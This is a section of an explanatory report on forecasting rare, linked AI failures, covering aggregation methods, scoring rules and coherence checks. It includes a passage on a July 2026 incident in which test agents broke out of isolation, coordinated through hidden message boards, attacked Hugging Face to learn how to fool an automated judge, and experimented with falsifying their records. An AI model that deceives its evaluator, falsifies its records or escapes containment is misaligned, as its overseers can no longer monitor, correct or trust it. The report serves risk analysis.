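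The 24 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that AI helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If every catastrophe on the list involved dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5 percent. Experts rated each risk separately, so the survey gives no way to choose between these figures.

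### Using conditional questions to find a common cause

Researchers can look for common causes by asking experts first about a condition, and then about each harm with and without it. If several harms are much more likely when the condition holds, it may be a common cause. The 2026 panel's answers show this pattern for the pace of AI progress. Rapid progress raises the forecast of a catastrophe, and the median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion. Experts also gave about a 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

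The hidden-factor calculation used earlier for the three checks also works for separate harms. Suppose rapid progress has a probability of 20 percent, and two kinds of harm each have a 1 percent chance if progress is slow and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid. Each has an overall chance of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

If the two were independent, both would happen with a probability of 0.018², or 0.032 percent. The correct figure, assuming that the pace of progress is the only link between them, is

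0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.058%,

which is almost twice as high. With three such harms, the correct probability of all three is more than four times what independence would imply.

The same arithmetic can reveal contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that most banks will use the same AI model, and thinks a $100 billion payments failure has a 5 percent chance if they do and a 1 percent chance if they don't. The overall chance of the failure must then be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%. If the forecaster has already estimated it at 0.5 percent, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. This check is particularly useful for small probabilities because it relies partly on predicting how banks will buy software, which people may find easier.

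A higher probability under some condition doesn't prove that the condition causes the harm. Someone told to imagine rapid progress by 2030 may also assume that governments failed to regulate AI, and weak regulation might account for part of the added risk. The institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress. An analyst can ask forecasters what else they assumed, or specify the level of regulation in the question, though each added detail makes the scenario less likely to match what happens.

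### The conditional-trees study

Someone still has to think of the conditions. To find them, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked each person for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000. From the answers, they wrote 75 questions with precise criteria. A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network that arranges such questions as branches.

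Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. A question has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if the event would change the forecaster's mind completely.

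In Karger's example from the project with 22 participants, the skeptics gave a 1 percent chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it didn't, as they expected, their estimate would hardly change. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, would be only about 0.02 percentage points.

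McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with an answer due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

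The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Another was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would, for example, freeze assets in a way that affects at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year, or keep 5 percent of voters from taking part in a national election. Both questions are useful for studying linked failures. An ineffectual response to one disaster would suggest that the same authorities might also fail to contain others.

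Eight forecasters are too few to support much confidence in the exact ratio. They were all relatively skeptical about AI risk, and they made difficult judgments very quickly. The comparison also favours the new method, because people who use forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The forecasters were also predicting how they would change their own minds, and McCaslin and colleagues can't check those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

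The method is also slow. It took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions after each interview in future. For the payments agent, a bank could interview a few engineers, fraud investigators and regulators, and ask each what they would most want to know before estimating the chance of a serious failure. If several of them independently named the same condition, such as how many banks use the same model, that condition would be a good candidate for a common cause.

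### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a $100 billion payments failure by 2035 at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 5.2 percent. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives about 0.7 percent, so the mean is nearly eight times as high.

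| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 60% | 1% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Three more people give 5% | 5% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

The mean is correct if one of the five experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. It then averages over five possible states of the world, as the payments example did over two possible miss rates. The mean also includes the warning from the expert who gave 20 percent, who may know of a way to fail that the others have missed. But that one forecast accounts for more than three-quarters of the total, so a single exaggeration can determine the result.

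The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight whether it is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent or between 1 and 10 percent. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't generally true when averaging the probabilities. Methods like this have a good record on ordinary questions. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averaging of log-odds, a version that gives some forecasters more influence, among the ways to extract the wisdom of a crowd.

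For very small probabilities, however, this method depends on distinctions people may be unable to make. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. In the table, changing one expert's answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million more than halves the result, and changing it to zero would make the result zero. The public survey suggests that a change of format alone can shift answers by much more than that hundredfold difference.

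The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it is the safest choice when some participants have misunderstood the question or typed the wrong number of zeros. But the expert who gave 20 percent also has little effect on it, even if that expert has the best reasons. For an insurer that has to set aside money for the expected loss, the median can be much too low.

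### When the experts have read the same report

All three methods can go wrong when forecasters share sources, as they often do in a field with few specialists and a few well-known estimates. Suppose everyone starts with odds of 1 to 100, and each of five experts finds a separate piece of evidence that halves the odds. Each expert will say about 0.5 percent. Someone who had all five pieces would halve the odds five times and get 1 to 3,200, or about 0.03 percent. An analyst who knows the evidence is independent should therefore give a probability lower than the average. But if all five experts read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and 0.5 percent is the right answer.

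Copied forecasts are a particular problem for the median. In the last row of the table, three newcomers give 5 percent because they read the same report as the expert who gave that figure. The median rises from 1 to 5 percent and the geometric mean of odds doubles. The mean barely moves, but only because it was already close to 5 percent. If the newcomers had copied the expert who gave 20 percent, the mean would have risen to 10.8 percent.

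To limit this, an analyst can ask each expert for a forecast and its main sources before any discussion. The analyst then averages the forecasts that relied on the same source before combining them with the rest. In the example, the four forecasts of 5 percent would count as one, and the results would be the same as for the original five experts. This may give the four too little weight if the newcomers checked the report's reasoning and could have rejected it, because their agreement is then some evidence that the report is right. In that case, the four forecasts together deserve more weight than one expert's forecast but less than four separate ones.

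## Testing whether a forecast neglects rare, linked failures

The combined forecast may still leave out linked failures or exaggerate them, however an analyst combines the experts' answers. Analysts can look for these errors by scoring forecasts against outcomes, comparing older AI forecasts with how AI has developed, checking whether a set of probabilities contradicts itself, and seeing whether real incidents match the scenarios on the list. Scores and track records can show that forecasts run too high or too low, but only after many questions have an answer. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. A real incident can reveal a missing scenario, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen again.

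### How scoring rules treat rare events

The two most common scoring rules use the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(p − y)²,

and lower is better. The logarithmic score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and closer to zero is better. Both are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score only by reporting what they really believe.

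They treat small probabilities very differently, as two forecasts of the same event show.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

Suppose the true probability is 1 percent and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. This tenfold error makes the average Brier score less than 1 percent worse, but it makes the average logarithmic score 25 percent worse.

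The average Brier score on a mixed set of questions can hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about events with an even chance and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who gives every event its base rate averages 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. One who predicts every rare event perfectly, but does no better than the base rate on the rest, averages (0.25 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.125 overall. Another who gives the rare events their base rate, but cuts the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. Ranking people by their average Brier score will therefore mostly select those who are good at ordinary questions. Analysts can avoid this by scoring the rare questions separately.

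Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. The second forecast is more useful but looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. Both scoring rules correctly give it a better score. Similarly, an analyst who gives each of 100 AI failures a 1 percent chance might look well calibrated without knowing anything about which are likely.

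Mistakes in recording outcomes matter more for rare events. Paleka and colleagues mention error rates of 1 to 5 percent in one set of automatically generated questions. If events have a true probability of 0.1 percent and 1 percent of the answers are wrong, the records will show events happening about 1.1 percent of the time. A forecaster who said 1 percent would then score better than one who correctly said 0.1 percent.

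### What a hundred quiet questions show

Even with perfect records, forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 independent events a 1 percent chance each, another gives them 0.1 percent, and none of them happens. The probability of this result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, under the first forecast and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent, under the second. It therefore favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such questions without an event. A single event among the 100 would favour the higher forecast by about 4 to 1.

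Linked questions are even less informative. If the 100 events fell into ten groups, and the events within each group happened together or not at all, they would amount to only ten questions. Seeing none of them happen would then favour the lower forecast by only 1.09 to 1. If all 100 shared one cause, the ratio would be 1.01 to 1, which is practically no evidence. A year without failures at twenty banks that use the same payments agent therefore doesn't count as twenty separate years of evidence.

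A mistake about shared causes could go unnoticed for years in the case of the payments agent. An analyst who treats the three checks as independent expects 0.01 failures a year, while one who thinks a tenth of each check's misses are shared expects 0.107. Even if the second analyst is right, there is about a one-in-three chance of no failures in ten years, and that record would favour the first analyst's estimate by about 2.6 to 1.

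The analysts can settle their disagreement much faster by planting errors, as described earlier. One expects the second check to miss 10 percent of the errors that got past the first, while the other, who assumes shared causes, expects 18 percent. If 100 planted errors get past the first check and the second misses 18 of them, that result is almost 20 times as likely under the shared-cause forecast as under the other.

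### Winning a tournament by betting on the shared cause

A shared cause also affects which forecasters score best. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about US politics and the economy in 2025, written before the 2024 presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both outcomes and averages them. A forecaster who assumes one candidate will win is more likely to get the top score, because a correct guess improves the forecasts on many questions at once, though a wrong guess harms them all. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

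A forecaster who ignores a rare failure will usually score better than one who forecasts it honestly. If a fault in a shared AI model has a 5 percent chance each year of making 20 banks fail together, the honest forecast for each bank is 5 percent. A rival who forecasts zero will have the better Brier score in 19 years out of 20. The rival does slightly worse on average, 0.05 compared with 0.0475, but has a 60 percent chance of still being ahead after ten years. A company that hired the tournament's winner would probably hire the person who ignored the shared fault.

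Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single event can't decide the result. This works well for elections, which happen every few years, but it would take decades for a failure expected once in twenty years. A tournament organiser can at least group the questions that share a cause and count each group once.

### Checking the tail separately

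A forecast of losses is a distribution, and its tail can be wrong even when the rest is accurate. According to Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, no proper scoring rule can reliably tell the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes or using several scoring rules together doesn't solve this. For example, a forecast that is right about all but the largest one in a million losses will get almost exactly the same average score as the true distribution, however badly it misjudges those losses.

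Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail in two parts. For a loss Y, a high threshold t and an additional amount x,

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x given Y > t).

The first factor, occurrence, is the chance that a loss passes the threshold. The second, severity, describes how far past it the loss goes. To check occurrence, an analyst compares the number of losses above the threshold with the number forecast. To check severity, the analyst takes each loss above the threshold and finds its percentile within the part of the forecast above the threshold. If the forecast is right, those percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The forecast is tail calibrated if both checks hold as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss.

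A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. Doubling the correct probability of every large loss makes a forecast wrong about how often such losses happen, but not about how bad they are when they do. Allen and colleagues also describe a forecaster who predicts dangerous conditions as often as they occur, but on the wrong occasions. Large losses happen about as often as this forecaster predicts, but they are far worse than predicted because the forecaster usually expected mild conditions at the time. Forecasters who know that a hidden factor makes failures cluster, but can't tell when it is present, risk the same error.

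The method needs many large losses. Suppose a bank's forecast uses a tail exponent of 1.5 when the true exponent is 1.1. The forecast implies that a tenth of the losses above $100 million will exceed $464 million, but the true share is 18 percent. With 20 losses above $100 million, the bank would expect two that large and get between three and four on average, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200, it would expect 20 and get about 37. Allen and colleagues tested their method on European rainfall, for which forecasters have thousands of days of records. There is no comparable record of AI failures, so for now the method is more useful for showing how much data a claim about the tail would need.

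### AI progress and earlier forecasts

The best-known errors in past AI forecasts were predictions of less progress, and later progress, than actually occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even a perfect forecaster will sometimes give a 2.3 percent chance to an event that then happens, and this result alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by less than 4 to 1.

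Forecasts of more distant milestones have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys taken a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly reports that, within nine months, its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact. None of these questions has a final answer yet, which Sarma and colleagues list as a basic weakness of the field. But if the newer estimates are better, the older ones gave too little probability to fast progress.

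These forecasts were about what AI can do, and errors in them don't translate directly into errors about harm. A forecaster could expect capable payments agents later than they arrive but also expect banks to give them more freedom than they do, and the two errors might cancel out. More capable AI could also make linked failures rarer, if companies use it to find weak safeguards, or more common, if they use it to replace the people who monitor those safeguards. The record is a good reason to distrust a risk forecast that is low only because it assumes slow progress, but it doesn't justify multiplying every forecast of harm by some factor.

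### Forecasts of events without a date

Some evidence suggests that forecasters also make the opposite error and give probabilities that are too high. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared two kinds of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 775 questions, the answer came on a scheduled date, such as an election result. The other 798 were about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the dissolution of a parliament. Nearly every question about an AI disaster is of this second kind. When forecasters gave a 25 percent chance, 23.2 percent of the scheduled events happened, but only 17.1 percent of the events with deadlines did.

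Hoga and Lehmann think the cause is impatience. A forecaster who gives a high probability to an event gets credit as soon as it happens, but one who gives a low probability has to wait until the deadline. If people prefer earlier rewards, they gain by exaggerating. In the simplest version, with an early and a late period and a Brier score, the best number to report is

(p + e × r) ÷ (1 + e × r),

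where p is the true probability of the event, e is the probability that it happens early, and r is the extra value of an early reward. If p is 1 percent, e is half of that and an early reward is worth 50 percent more, the forecaster should report about 1.25 percent.

The difference persisted when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's two kinds of predictions and balanced the topics. People might still overestimate sudden events for reasons unrelated to rewards. But on a limited set of questions about whether an event would *not* happen, the forecasts were too low, which fits impatience better than a general fear of sudden events.

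This result is harder to apply to rare disasters. Hoga and Lehmann fitted a straight line to forecasts and results, and it gives negative frequencies for forecasts below about 4 percent, so it can't correct a forecast of 1 percent. Half of the predictions were made less than 118 days ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow over longer periods. Still, in their formula the exaggeration of a rare event is at most a factor of 1 + r. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. For impatience alone to explain that gap, the experts would have to value early credit at least 35 times as much as late credit, even if the superforecasters were perfectly patient.

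Hoga and Lehmann favour a simple remedy, in which an organiser asks whether something will have happened by a given date and holds back all rewards until then. This works less well for experts who make public warnings, because nobody can delay the praise they get when a warning comes true. Hoga and Lehmann also cite earlier work on the "forecaster's dilemma". People tend to look back at forecasts only after a disaster, which makes a person who predicts disaster every year look better than a skilled forecaster. Anyone who judges AI forecasters should therefore include the years in which no disaster happened.

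### Testing language models on the past

Some risk models now get their numbers from language models, which can be tested quickly by asking them about events that have already happened. Paleka and colleagues explain why such tests can overstate the models' accuracy. Suppose someone tests a model in 2025 with an old question on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no. In one collection of test questions, at least 3.8 percent were about events that had resolved early and needed no forecasting.

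Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only after the pandemic began. Questions written from old news stories also misrepresent linked failures, because newspapers seldom report near misses. A test built from such questions will contain too many failures and hardly any cases in which the last safeguard worked. The surest test is to record a model's forecasts of future events and wait for the outcomes, which takes as long as it does with human forecasters.

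### Adding up the experts' answers

A coherence test compares several answers that should be consistent with each other, so it can be done without waiting. The table below extends the earlier calculation for the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which 18 risks each had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. For simplicity, each risk in the table has a probability of exactly 10 percent.

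| How the 18 risks are linked | Chance of at least one | Average number that cause a catastrophe, if any does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 2.1 |
| More likely together under one hidden condition | 49% | 3.7 |
| All happen together or not at all | 10% | 18 |

In the middle row, a condition with a 20 percent chance of occurring raises each risk from 2.5 percent to 40 percent.

The average number of risks that cause a catastrophe is 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 in every row. Dividing 1.8 by the chance of at least one gives the last column, the average number of risks involved when a catastrophe happens. An analyst can use this column to question an expert. If an expert gives each of the 18 risks 10 percent but puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 16 percent, she is implying that a catastrophe would, on average, fall under about 11 of the 18 headings. She may believe that, because the headings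 overlap, but if she doesn't, she should change some of her numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied a chance of roughly 16 percent that an AI-driven event by 2031 will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to dangerous capabilities alone, even though their death threshold was much higher, at a million, and their financial threshold was the same. Their chance of at least one of the risks must therefore be at least 21.5 percent, however much the risks overlap.

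The two surveys measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. The Delphi experts could count harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which might kill nobody and have no clear price. They also assumed that nobody would take further precautions, while the panel could expect some. The 21.5 percent is a mean, and the 16 percent comes from medians. The two groups were also mostly different people, and a gap between groups doesn't show that any one person is incoherent. Asking the same experts both questions, with one definition of harm, would be more useful.

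Assuming practical precautions removes one of these differences, but the estimates are still puzzling. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent under that assumption, so if the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be at least 71 percent. Hardly any forecaster of AI risk gives a number that high for the next five years. Either the experts thought the risks overlapped heavily, or many of them would have lowered their estimates for each risk after seeing the combined probability.

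A coherent forecast can still neglect rare, linked failures. A forecaster who gives every such failure zero probability never contradicts himself. Two experts can also both be coherent while one gives a failure ten times the probability that the other does.

### The July 2026 attack and the list of pathways

An analyst checks a list's coverage by comparing it with an event that happened after the list was written. The 2026 panel finished its survey on 10 June. Its forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and infrastructure errors. They next named military systems, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

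A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' task was to exploit software flaws, and each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined some of OpenAI's records over six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

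The attack was far too small to count as the disaster in the panel's question, so it doesn't show that anyone's probability was wrong. It matches the heading "cyberattacks", but so would almost any digital incident. In its first announcement, which Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes, Hugging Face said the attack fitted its industry's more specific forecast of an "agentic attacker". The company didn't yet know that the attack came from another firm's safety test. Forecasters were right that AI agents would break into companies, but a security team that expected a criminal to be controlling them would have looked for the wrong cause.

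Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack was a natural result of two known facts: AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. As with the parts of the DC-10, a forecaster could have listed both facts and still not asked what would happen if a hacking test gave agents a reason to cheat.

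*A bíró, aki ott sem volt*, from the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes several conditions that contributed to the failure. Between 30 and 40 percent of the test tasks were faulty, and some were impossible to solve as intended. Training had rewarded the agents only for success, so an agent that got stuck had a reason to look for another way. The agents could communicate when they shouldn't have been able to. In June, a security alert warned staff about unusual activity connected with the tests, but they let the tests continue. Researchers who spoke to Scientific American thought the test environment was poorly isolated and poorly monitored, though one said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

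These conditions made one another worse. Faulty tasks gave many agents the same problem at the same time, and communication let one agent's discovery spread to the rest. According to Qubit, 688 of 1,206 agents (57 percent) joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of joining, the expected number would have been about 12. The agents also all relied on the same safeguard, isolation, much like three checks that run on one model.

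A forecaster who searched an incident database in June would have found none of these cases, although at least one was already under way. CBS News reports that researchers later discovered another message board, with about 18,000 messages, that OpenAI's agents had started in May.

### What an investigator had wrongly assumed

In an August 2026 Substack post, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, listed what she had got wrong between OpenAI's first disclosure and the investigation. She knew that more than one model was involved, but assumed that a few agents had got out separately or that some had started others. She had heard that agents left notes for each other, but thought this might be a garbled account of something ordinary.

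She was also wrong to assume that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated judge would read the record of their work and reject any cheating. Most of those that attacked wanted to learn more about this judge so they could fool it. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others, and some experimented with falsifying their records.

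Cotra knew the event had happened and was guessing at its explanation from an incomplete account, so this wasn't a failed forecast. It is still useful evidence about coverage, because she specialises in such risks and yet pictured several small, separate failures instead of one large, connected one. One person's recollection can't show how common this habit is, but if it also affects people who imagine future incidents, their lists could include the right kind of event and still underestimate the number of attackers, their coordination and the damage.

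### Whether ordinary negligence explains it

Several critics think the attack shows poor management rather than a new kind of danger. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and that much of the alarm repeated the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. He also notes that METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards worked. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that talk of rogue agents could hinder official investigations, which should examine how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. Other services may also have had weak security. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, a Georgetown researcher says of the agents' access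 to accounts on those services that "the front door was left open".

The evidence for negligence is strong, especially the faulty tasks and the June warning. Higgins goes too far when he suggests that the agents coordinated because they had instructions to, since the investigators found that OpenAI hadn't expected or allowed it. Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that an AI system doing harm while pursuing a task is exactly what people mean by misalignment, even if a better test environment would have stopped it.

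A forecaster doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because the harm required both agents that would break rules to succeed and a company that failed to contain them. The forecast depends on the chance of both happening together. Negligence might even raise it, because companies often make ordinary mistakes, while a failure that took a brilliant plan by the agents might be rare. According to CBS News, Anthropic and Meta soon revealed that their models had also reached outside networks during tests, apparently with less serious results. Negligence can also be a common cause of several failures, since a team in a hurry may write bad tasks, build weak barriers and ignore a warning.

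The comparison with the panel's list is informal, because nobody had said beforehand what would count as a match. A formal coverage test would have forecasters write down, before any incident, who or what might start it, which safeguards would fail and why they would fail together. After each incident, judges who didn't know who made the forecasts or what probabilities they gave would mark which of the incident's conditions were on the list. The test would take a while to become informative. If incidents were unrelated, a list that misses a quarter of them would still cover ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. Small incidents also may not resemble the large ones that matter most.

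## Reporting the estimate and using it in decisions

Most of these tests take years to produce results, and people usually have to decide before then. Analysts should therefore report which scenarios the estimate covers, how they treated links between failures, how wide the plausible range is, and how much the estimate changes when the main assumptions change.

### A short report on the payments agent

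A report for the banks might begin like this:

> This estimate covers serious failures of the payments agent in one year. It includes dangerous errors that pass all three checks, thefts of the agent's credentials, and double payments after a network slowdown. It leaves out sabotage by staff, any gradual weakening of the checks, and causes that nobody has thought of. Nobody has measured how often the checks miss the same errors, so the table gives results under two assumptions about that rate.

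| | Checks are independent | A tenth of each check's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that pass all three checks | 0.010 a year | 0.107 a year |
| Stolen credentials | 0.020 a year | 0.020 a year |
| Double payments | 0.010 a year | 0.010 a year |
| Total | 0.040 a year | 0.137 a year |
| Roughly once in | 25 years | 7 years |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 33% | 75% |
| Expected yearly loss at $1 billion a failure | $40 million | $137 million |

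Theft causes half of the failures in the first column, so a bank would start by protecting the credentials. Errors that pass the checks cause more than three-quarters of the failures in the second column, so a bank that saw only one column might work on the wrong problem.

A second table can show the total number of failures a year when one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Checks are independent | Some misses are shared |
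|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Each check misses two errors in ten | 0.110 | 0.288 |
| Thefts happen once in 500 years | 0.022 | 0.119 |
| Network slowdowns happen twice as often | 0.050 | 0.147 |
| Only 1% of misses are shared | – | 0.050 |
| 30% of misses are shared | – | 0.333 |

Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. If each check misses 20 percent of errors and 30 percent of those misses are shared, the total is 0.66 a year. The cost of a failure matters even more. If one failure in ten spreads and costs $100 billion, as in the first version of this example, the expected loss rises to $436 million a year in the first column of the report and about $1.5 billion in the second.

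Jackson and colleagues point out that an error in an input matters less if the result barely changes when that input varies widely. The frequency of network slowdowns is one such input, so the banks needn't put much effort into estimating it. Participants in their workshop also wanted analysts to record the evidence behind each assumption, and to update the estimate when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. A fixed yearly review could come too late to account for such a change.

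### What a lower bound can show

Many AI risk models leave out so many scenarios that they may give only a lower bound on the risk. This is a problem when a regulator sets a limit. Suppose the limit for the payments agent is one failure every five years, or 0.2 a year. The estimate of 0.137 is below the limit, but if the missing scenarios add 0.1, the true rate is 0.237, which is over the limit. A lower bound can therefore show that a system exceeds the limit, but not that it meets it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

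Comparing safeguards is easier, because missing scenarios do not change the comparison if neither safeguard affects them. If better protection for the credentials prevents 0.015 failures a year and numbering each payment prevents 0.010, the first prevents 0.005 more. But the comparison can be wrong if a safeguard does affect a missing scenario. For example, an extra check that holds more genuine payments would also cause more double payments, and an analyst who had left double payments off the list would count only the benefit of the check.

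Calling 0.137 failures a year a lower bound also assumes that the analyst hasn't overestimated how often the listed scenarios happen. If thefts actually happen once in 500 years and only 1 percent of misses are shared, the three scenarios add up to 0.032 failures a year, and the true total could be well below 0.137.

### What averaging several models can repair

Workshop participants came close to agreeing that the field needs several risk models instead of one. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit may not be the best one for choosing safeguards. Similar results from models with different assumptions offer some reassurance, and differences in the results show which assumptions matter most.

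An analyst can also average the results. Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day, but AI risk models have almost no outcomes to check against, so the weights would depend largely on judgment. Weighting the two versions of the payments estimate equally gives an average of 0.089 failures a year.

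Averaging the models' results helps when the models make separate mistakes in opposite directions. It can't correct a mistake they all share, because an average is never higher than the highest result or lower than the lowest. For example, if every model leaves out stolen credentials, the average will leave them out too.

Averaging two teams' estimates can understate the total risk when each team has found a scenario that the other missed. Suppose one team's model includes theft, at 0.02 a year, but not double payments, and the other's includes double payments, at 0.01 a year, but not theft. Averaging the two totals gives 0.015 a year, but the correct figure for both scenarios together is 0.03. The teams should merge their lists of scenarios before they average their estimates.

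### One number and two possible worlds

An average can also hide disagreement about what kind of world we live in. Bates made this argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The question was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, would be to escape human control and cause a catastrophe if someone built it.

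Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7 percent. When Bates asked the same people for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2 percent. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Bates used their geometric mean, 1.6 percent, as the headline figure.

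The results are mostly low because one low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Five steps at 60 percent each give a product of 7.8 percent. If one of the five falls to 10 percent, the product falls to 1.3 percent, and raising another to 100 percent increases it only to 2.2 percent.

Critics of the essay objected to the geometric mean. Suppose the AI model behind the payments agent is equally likely to be sound, with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this decade, or flawed, with a 40 percent chance. Out of 1,000 separate agents like this, about 500 would be flawed and 205 would fail, so an insurer should use a probability of 20.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6 percent, and an insurer that priced by that figure would lose money. The simple mean is the right way to average over possible states of the world, as in the earlier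 example of five experts.

Another objection is that Bates mixed answers from different people, which hides any tendency to be pessimistic about every step, which Carlsmith's reviewers seemed to have. Bates later gave approximate figures showing how much each choice matters.

| | Geometric mean | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

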